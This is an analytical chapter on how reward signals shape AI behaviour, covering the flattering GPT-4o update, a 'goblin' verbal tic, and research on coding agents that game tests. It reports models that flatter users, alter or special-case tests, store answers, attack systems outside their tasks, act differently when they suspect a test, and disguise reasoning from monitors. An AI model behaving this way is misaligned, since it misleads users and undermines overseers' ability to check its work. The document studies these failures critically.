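The preference flips at a weight of 0.4. With only two answers, the standardised scores are always +1 and −1, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. If the main reward gave both answers the same score, the flattering one would win at any weight above zero. A signal's influence therefore depends both on its own weight and on how much the answers' scores differ on the other signals.

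OpenAI does not give its weights, but researchers at Meta have published an experiment that does. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a reply. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and then trained three versions with different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

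| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, which users evidently enjoyed. They also included more goodbyes, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye on every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. ChatGPT later had both kinds of problem, too much of something users like and a meaningless verbal habit.

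### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. It praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

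Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

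A thumbs-up is harder to interpret than a thumbs-down, which usually means that something went wrong. A user whose business plan gets a glowing review has good reason to press thumbs-up, and may not find out for months that the plan was bad.

### Why the tests and the trial looked good

OpenAI tested the new version in several ways before release, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. Results from the automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. Some of the company's researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

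OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared a small number of users' responses to the new version with responses to the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the company judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in them. Meta's experiment shows how misleading this can be, because a company that looked only at hearts would have chosen the version with the lowest helpfulness score.

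OpenAI also has expert testers, experienced staff who talk to each new model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Some of them said this model "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, though the company had discussed that risk for some time, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers had misgivings they could not fully explain. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the trial over its testers. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, although vague misgivings are often mistaken. The testers' doubts deserved extra weight here because the trial was not independent of the training.

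A clearer written statement of intent would not have helped much, because OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy. The launch tests did not measure it, and the new reward sometimes favoured it. The company promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when metrics are good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Long-term satisfaction may be a better measure than a click, but it has a similar weakness. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. If people come back to a chatbot that flatters them, measuring whether they come back will not reveal the flattery.

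### How much of the flattery came from ratings?

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and it has not reported retraining the model with the changes removed one at a time. It is also unclear how new the ratings were. In its first statement, OpenAI said it regularly used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in training, but in its fuller account it said this update added the reward.

Later research gives the theory qualified support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human judgements about pairs of answers. In all three, people preferred the more validating answer slightly more often, but much of this preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. When a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by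 23 percentage points, but annotators for a dataset designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less validating one. People who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT are probably more like the Chatbot Arena visitors.

The same researchers found some support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

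Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy arises before a model learns from preferences. They tested three open models after each stage of training. On a measure of social flattery, the models scored 41 to 53 per cent after learning to predict text, and 75 to 84 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Training on preferences then made little difference. Across three measures and three models, it increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

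This is consistent with OpenAI's account, because the three models are small and learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, not from a new stream of user ratings. The April update suddenly made an existing model more sycophantic, and a change in rewards could plausibly have caused that. But if Yang and colleagues are right, the version that OpenAI restored was probably fairly sycophantic too, and removing the ratings would not have eliminated the sycophancy.

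### A reward for being nerdy

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar. The company searched for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and their frequency did not seem alarming at the time.

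The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". On those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as ChatGPT's other responses.

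The prompt could explain some of this, since a goblin metaphor is playful language. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained creature words with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

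OpenAI wanted a playful style and used the reward as a proxy for it. The company does not explain why the reward favoured these creatures over other kinds of wordplay. The reward may have scored some early goblin metaphors highly because they were playful, and continued to score such metaphors highly long after they stopped being funny.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also became more common in answers written without that prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if they doubled from 100 to 200 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, they might have doubled from 1 to 2 per 10,000 without it.

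Such a spread is not very surprising, because the same model writes the answers under every personality. Training that makes goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely elsewhere unless something teaches the model to keep the settings apart. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could then strengthen the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
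3. The tic becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

The loop resembles the one at Wells Fargo, where sales produced by gaming the goals raised the next year's goals. It can also pass a habit from one model to its successor. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

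The evidence that the tic spread is good but indirect. Mentions of goblins rose together in the two settings, and the tic appeared in data that could have spread it. The clearest test would be to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had outside that personality. OpenAI therefore gave Codex an instruction that began "Never talk about goblins". The instruction appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes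 Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. Users noticed it, and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that the resulting discussion led OpenAI to publish its explanation in April.

### Why flattery is harder to remove than goblins

People often press thumbs-up because an answer helped them, so OpenAI would lose useful information if it ignored user ratings. But people also press it when an answer flatters them, although some encouragement is appropriate. OpenAI therefore has to give the ratings a weight that keeps most of the benefit, as with the bonus on a distorted measure in the two-task model. The habit of mentioning goblins was an accident of style with no value of its own, so the company could remove the reward behind it and lose little.

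Mentions of goblins are also much easier to detect than excessive praise, because anyone can search for a word, but judging whether praise is excessive means deciding what the user's work deserved. People who find goblins annoying complain, while people who receive too much praise often don't, which is the same difficulty Kerr's insurance company had with overpaid claims.

People want only so much flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and public policy, some after talking to a chatbot. Participants rated a deliberately more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot also favoured whatever the participant was already inclined to do, yet talking to it brought people with opposite inclinations closer together. They seem to have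 picked up useful information and allowed for the chatbot's bias.

These results are a reason to doubt that flattery always wins users over or always misleads them. They may not apply to someone upset about a quarrel with a partner, and OpenAI said one of its main lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### Flattery in 2026

ChatGPT's most obvious flattery has declined since GPT-4o. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) summarises results from Kirgis and colleagues, who rated the intensity of overt praise and sycophancy in long conversations, with 3 as the strongest rating. The average in ChatGPT fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5.

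Subtler forms remain common. Klem and Peters used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one test, the forum had judged every poster to be at fault, and the researchers looked for answers that validated the poster, softened the criticism or accepted the poster's version of events. In another, they gave each model both sides of the same conflict and counted how often it excused both people. They tested each model in the ordinary app and through the API, the connection that software developers use. These are the combined rates:

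| Model | In the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Researchers mostly test models through the API, so they may underestimate the problem for ordinary users. But the percentages probably overstate it in one respect, because some softened criticism is just tact. Excusing both sides of a quarrel is harder to defend, and ChatGPT did so 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API.

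Excessive praise is less frequent, but its rate varies widely by subject. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) compared the praise in each answer with what the user's contribution and expected ability warranted. They found excessive praise in 15.1 per cent of answers from GPT-5.4 and 12.0 per cent from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates were 53.9 and 41.9 per cent in moral reasoning, while Claude's rate in chemistry was 0.3 per cent.

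Anthropic found a similar pattern when it ran an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It reported sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sycophancy seems most common where questions have no agreed right answer and users are most likely to want reassurance.

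The industry as a whole has not clearly improved either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, and they found no significant trend in this imbalance since 2024. They measured only the balance of arguments, so gushing praise could still have declined.

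### Were the fixes superficial?

Some critics called OpenAI's response to the goblins superficial. They argued that the real problem was a training process the company did not understand well, and that a far more capable AI system might not let its developers reverse such a mistake.

The criticism fits the instruction in Codex, which suppressed the words but left the model's habit of using them. The emergency change to ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 was a similar stopgap. The criticism is less fair to the rest of OpenAI's response, because removing the reward and filtering the data addressed the causes the company had identified. The investigation also produced new tools for tracing odd behaviour to its source.

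A lasting fix for flattery is harder to specify. If a developer replaces user ratings with an automated grader, words like "supportive" in the grader's instructions can bring the problem back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to have this effect and trained a small model with graders that either emphasised or played down each one. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Correction can also go too far. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but expresses a reservation about "wet blanket" responses.

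The critics' argument is strongest for habits that nobody has noticed yet. A filter for creature words does nothing about other verbal habits, and OpenAI counted mentions of goblins in November 2025 only because one of its researchers had happened to see a few.

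## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

AI companies reward their coding models largely for passing tests, and the models have learned to game the tests as well as to write programs. The companies use tests because a developer can run code and see whether it passes, which seems to avoid the problem with user ratings, which are unreliable because people like to be flattered.

### Why tests became the reward

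*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual method. Developers collect problems that have already been fixed in public software projects. They give the model the code from before the fix and a description of the problem, but hold back tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The model works on the code, then a program runs the tests and rewards the model if they pass. Nobody has to judge the result, so a company can repeat this on a very large scale.

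Coding agents also write more code than any developer can review. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench* that this often leaves the tests as the only check on an agent's work, both in training and in use.

A program can pass its tests without being correct. An agent can change or delete the tests, write code that recognises the test cases, or find somebody else's answer. GenProg, the repair tool that deleted features to pass weak tests, could only rearrange lines of a program, whereas a coding agent can inspect and alter the files around the program. NIST, the American standards agency, writes that AI developers began to see reward hacking in language models as they turned to reinforcement learning for tasks such as software development.

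Under the standardised scores described in the section on ChatGPT, gaming the tests is rewarded most on hard problems. If seven of a model's eight attempts at an easy problem pass honestly, each pass scores about +0.38. If seven honest attempts at a hard problem fail and an eighth passes by gaming the tests, that pass scores about +2.65, seven times as much. Training then makes whatever the model did in that attempt more likely.

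Developers can't avoid this by leaving out hard problems. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing, so the useful problems are those it solves only some of the time. Gui was looking for such problems when he noticed that models were searching for the answers.

### A shortcut the model could recognise

In a well-known early example of reward hacking, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. It had no general knowledge of boats or races, so it could not have recognised that its designers wanted something else.

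Modern language models can often recognise when a shortcut isn't what the user intended. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes how OpenAI's o3 model tampered with scoring programs or took the stored answers. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted.

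METR then tried adding a sentence or two to the instructions for one task. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to game the score. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Added to the instructions | Share of 20 runs with a plan to game |
|---|---|
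| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that the result would help research on Alzheimer's disease, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

The table shows that asking o3 to use intended methods did not solve the problem. If the request had cut the true rate to 20 per cent, say, 19 plans in 20 runs would have been practically impossible. The rise from 80 to 95 per cent is a difference of three runs, which could easily be chance, so the table does not show that the request made o3 worse.

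o3 did not behave like this everywhere. It gamed only 0.7 per cent of runs across one large collection of METR's tasks, but the rate was more than 43 times higher on another. METR suggests that this may be because the model could see the whole scoring program in the second collection, though those tasks may also have been harder. METR paid people for high scores on its tasks too, and knows of only one who gamed them in a similar way. People had simpler ways to cheat, however, such as starting the clock late, which a few did.

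o3 gamed METR's tests even though it received no reward for its score. METR therefore treats the gaming as a habit from training, where higher scores did earn a reward. Such behaviour can continue after the reward that produced it is removed. At Wells Fargo, by contrast, employees still had a quota to meet each time they opened a false account.

### What reinforcement learning adds

METR's tests involved programming and AI research. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could game its task, five of them with no coding. One resembles the sales schemes described earlier. On the last day of the quarter, the model has to record confirmed sales. The valid sales fall short of its quota, but its emails contain invalid ones it could add, such as a colleague's sale or one at too large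 a discount.

In another setting, a customer-service model has to send every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers checked whether it left the link out more often for an angry customer than for a friendly one. In a third, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, including one that recommends replacing the assistant. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models did so least often.

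To find out whether reinforcement learning was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of publicly released models. In each pair, a developer had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent, for example, would rise to between about 13 and 27 per cent.

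The smallest increase came from a pair in which the first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of models trained this way. On average, gaming rose by 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. The difference makes sense because the training included mathematics and coding problems. The smaller rise matters more for users because it suggests that gaming can carry over to tasks unlike those in training.

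The comparison has two weaknesses. Some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, so they may have gamed less because they couldn't get far enough to do it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had no access to the leading models' training records, so they can't tell how much of the gaming came from shortcuts that training had rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning that this training produces. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark of tool-using agents that supports the finding: reinforcement learning raised the rate of gaming from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent.

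Giving a model more time to reason had a smaller and less consistent effect. Overall, all the models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the difference was sometimes within the margin of error. In the sales setting, more reasoning made the Claude models game less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro game more.

### Giving the model permission to stop

To measure gaming, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took problems from two existing programming benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written task. For example, the task might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They instructed the model to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so it could pass only by gaming.

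GPT-5, the strongest model the researchers tested, passed 54 per cent of the larger problems when two tests contradicted each other. It passed 76 per cent when they instead changed a single expected answer, but only 2.9 per cent of short problems with one changed answer.

Instructions had a much larger effect here than in METR's experiment, at least on short problems. GPT-5 gamed 92 per cent of the short problems with contradictory tests when the researchers told it to follow the description and pass all the tests, but only 1 per cent when they told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The first two instructions couldn't both be followed, but GPT-5 still gamed more than 85 per cent of the problems when the researchers left out the demand to pass all the tests. On the larger problems, the stricter wording only lowered the rate of gaming from 66 to 54 per cent.

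Giving models a formal way to give up worked better on these larger problems. When GPT-5 could stop and flag a task for a human, its cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent. The rate for o3 fell from 49 to 12 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. METR's request not to cheat may have achieved so little because it ruled out one way of finishing the task without offering another. Wells Fargo employees were in a similar position, since the bank forbade gaming but gave them no acceptable way to report that a goal was out of reach.

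Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a similar option in three settings. Gaming fell sharply among OpenAI's and xAI's models, but stayed the same or rose slightly among the others. The option worked best in a data-entry job where one task file was empty. When the instructions let models skip a task they could not solve, Grok 4 invented an answer in 7 per cent of runs, and every other model did so in fewer than 3 per cent.

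The researchers also tried forbidding the specific gaming they were looking for. In the sales setting, this reduced invalid sales almost to zero. Such a precise prohibition will usually be harder to write for a real job, because an employer rarely knows every shortcut in advance.

Hiding the tests from the agent prevents most of the gaming that Zhong and colleagues measured, but it makes honest work harder. Letting the agent read the tests but not change them restores most of its performance on honest work. Read-only access reduced gaming most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which gamed mainly by editing the tests. It did not stop models from writing special cases for the test inputs.

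### Tests the agent cannot see

A developer can also withhold some tests from the agent and use them to check whether code that passes the visible tests actually works. Zhao and colleagues did this for 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a tool that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature on its own, while the held-out tests combine the same features as a user would. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test requires both in one query.

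The written specification requires these combinations, so a sound program should pass both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues measure gaming by the gap between the two pass rates. Nearly all the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the average gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts.

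Larger programs had larger gaps. At the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points in tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks of over 25,000 lines.

The most extreme example came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but later produced a program that simply stored the expected outputs of the visible tests:

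| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Stored answers | 97% | 0% |

The search procedure around Codex kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler. GenProg had the same weakness, but here the search threw away a partly working program it had already found.

### Gaming or incompetence?

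Few of the failures in SpecBench were so blatant. More often, an agent built each feature in isolation, and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, because the part that grouped rows could not use columns from a joined table. An honest but mediocre programmer could have written the same program, and Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate reward hacking.

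Some of the evidence supports the view that the gap measures incompetence. Weaker models had larger gaps, although they did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests. If agents could combine the features but had no reason to, adding combined tests to the visible set should have closed the gap. The gap did fall from 35 to 9 points in the database task. But it grew by 25 points in the compiler task and barely changed in several others, so the agents in those tasks probably could not combine the features.

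*EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of gaming by coding agents, also suggests that failing held-out tests is different from gaming. An AI judge reviewing the agents' work was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. But judges do less well on complicated work. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of gaming on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on larger ones. Some of the cases they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as the need to stay compatible with older software.

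The gap in SpecBench is therefore a better measure of distortion than of gaming. It shows how much a good score on the visible tests overstates the program's quality, whatever the reason. A company about to install the database would want to know this even if the agent had done its best.

### Do stronger models game more?

Studies give conflicting answers, partly because they count different things. Besides the two benchmarks above, Rogero describes an analysis by Cursor, which makes a coding tool:

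| Study | What it counts | Result for stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the written task | More gaming in general, but less in newer Claude models than in Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | The gap between visible and held-out pass rates | Smaller gaps |
| Cursor, as Rogero reports | Finding a known solution instead of working one out | More gaming in general, but not in GPT models |

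When a task can't be solved honestly, a more capable model can use its extra ability only to game the tests. If the task is difficult but solvable, that ability also helps it write a better program, which narrows the gap. Zhong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues could therefore both be right. The exceptions suggest that a model's training matters as well as its capability.

The difficulty of the problems also complicates the comparison. Gui gave nine models three attempts at each of 20 hard problems from three large software projects. He had removed the published fixes and cut off internet access, so there was no answer to find. Nearly all the models looked for one anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched the project's records first and then the rest of the machine. More models tended to search on the harder problems, and none searched on two of the easier ones.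 A strong model may therefore look honest on a standard benchmark simply because it seldom gets stuck.

METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that, on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain lasting power. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a commentary on the study, argues that developers in effect train models to be aggressive about "convincing us that they've solved the problem".

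Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with more gaming on the impossible versions of easier problems. Both results make sense because the tasks differed. On an impossible task, an agent that can already solve most of the problem has only the contradictory test left to deal with, while an agent facing a difficult problem may still need to understand a large program before it can game anything. The tasks in Gui's study had honest solutions, so models had less reason to look for a shortcut on the easy ones.

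The definition of gaming can change the result even for a single model. Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at public programming problems, and the auditor judged that 63 per cent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. Gui found almost no gaming by Claude Opus 4.8 on his problems, and concluded that Anthropic had resolved the earlier trouble with its models. Cursor's figure is a reason to doubt that conclusion. Gui had removed the known solutions, and he treats a routine look through a project's history as honest work, even if it reveals a later fix.

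He also counts it as honest when a model remembers a fix from its training data, but Endor Labs, a security company, counts it as cheating. It reported that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 coding tasks, the most it had recorded since tightening its instructions. Nearly all of these cases were remembered fixes. Remembering an answer spoils a test of whether a model can solve new problems, but it doesn't show that the model ignored anyone's wishes, and instructions can't make a model forget what it learned in training.

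### Results for newer models

According to Rogero, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on its main set of software tasks. METR did not consider the results a reliable measure of what the model could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement in the next model, which the company released in September.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on tests. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gave each model extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a system outside the assigned task. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and solved 1.3 per cent of the problems without cheating. OpenAI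 says it penalised cheating on other tasks during training but did not train the model on traps like this one.

The company also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model take the last step. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour of any kind 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also had fewer of the less serious flags for reward hacking, but it searched for passwords and similar credentials more often.

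Some of the improvement could come from the model recognising that it was in a test. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor. With those tasks left out, the new model still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. But the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information. The monitor may therefore have missed more of its misbehaviour.

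Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises that seemed to be accidentally connected to the internet. When the rules did not mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly excluded the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Stating the limit made a large difference with this model, unlike METR's requests to o3. This matters because people often don't think to state limits that seem obvious to them.

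Gaming also occurs in ordinary use. Rogero describes a study by the research organisation Transluce of transcripts in which people worked with coding agents. Transluce looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and found high rates of both. Nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained severe cases.

### When permission to game prevents worse behaviour

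*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, examines what else a model learns when training rewards it for gaming. As Rogero summarises it, a model that had learned to game its training tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked only the conversations would have missed it.

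The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The model could still game its tasks and receive the reward, but the instruction largely stopped the wider misbehaviour from developing. Developers use the instruction only in training, and the finished model receives ordinary instructions.

This result is surprising if rewards alone determine what an agent learns. In the two-task model of incentives, the agent's choice depends only on how she is paid for measured performance, so telling her what the principal wants changes nothing. The Anthropic researchers kept the same reward and changed only what they said they wanted, yet the model behaved differently in other situations.

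Rogero's explanation is that a model with permission to game the measure is still following instructions, even if the instructions are dubious. Without permission, training rewards it for doing something it can recognise as unwanted, and it may learn to disregard people's wishes more generally. Permission changes the stated intent to match what the measure rewards, whereas the usual advice is to repair the measure. Why this works is still poorly understood, so the explanation is only a plausible guess.

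If this is right, a false statement of intent can itself do harm. A developer who forbids gaming the tests but keeps rewarding it may end up with a worse model than one who admits that the tests are flawed. Wells Fargo branch employees received the same kind of contradictory message every day, though nobody has shown that people and language models learn from such messages in the same way.

Permission does not stop the model from gaming its training tasks, so a developer who wants working programs still has to improve the tests. It may also hide some of the wider misbehaviour instead of preventing it. *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that common remedies can leave such misbehaviour in place until something in the context triggers it. A safety test without the trigger would miss it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend the technique only as one protection among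 several.

The more obvious remedy is to penalise gaming whenever a monitor detects it. This reduces gaming, but METR warns that it also rewards any gaming subtle enough to escape the monitor. Rogero cites experiments by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which models penalised this way learned to disguise their reasoning while continuing to game. METR would rather use the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and repair them. Permission to game could help, because the weaknesses are easier to find when a model has no reason to hide its shortcuts.

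## How to specify objectives for AI systems

Repairing a scoring program each time a model games it is sensible but slow, because somebody has to find each weakness first. Researchers have also looked for more general approaches. One rules out a class of faulty rewards in advance. Others have the AI system consider what its designer meant as well as the written reward. All of these approaches depend on how a reward affects the system that receives it, which differs in some ways from how pay affects an employee.

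### Repairing the reward

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat-racing program from the previous section, which played CoastRunners. Players try to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

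Target points resemble reward shaping, a common training technique in which designers add smaller rewards along the way to a goal. Without them, an agent rewarded only at the finish may never get there by accident, which leaves it nothing to learn from. DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling to shaping rewards that changed the best strategy.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of shaping reward never does this. The designer gives each state s of the world a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

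F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its extra rewards, discounted to the start, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens at every later step. After n steps only two terms remain:

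γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks towards zero over time, leaving a total of −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every strategy gains or loses the same amount from a given starting point, so the best strategy is still the best. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) adds that nearly optimal strategies stay nearly optimal for the same reason.

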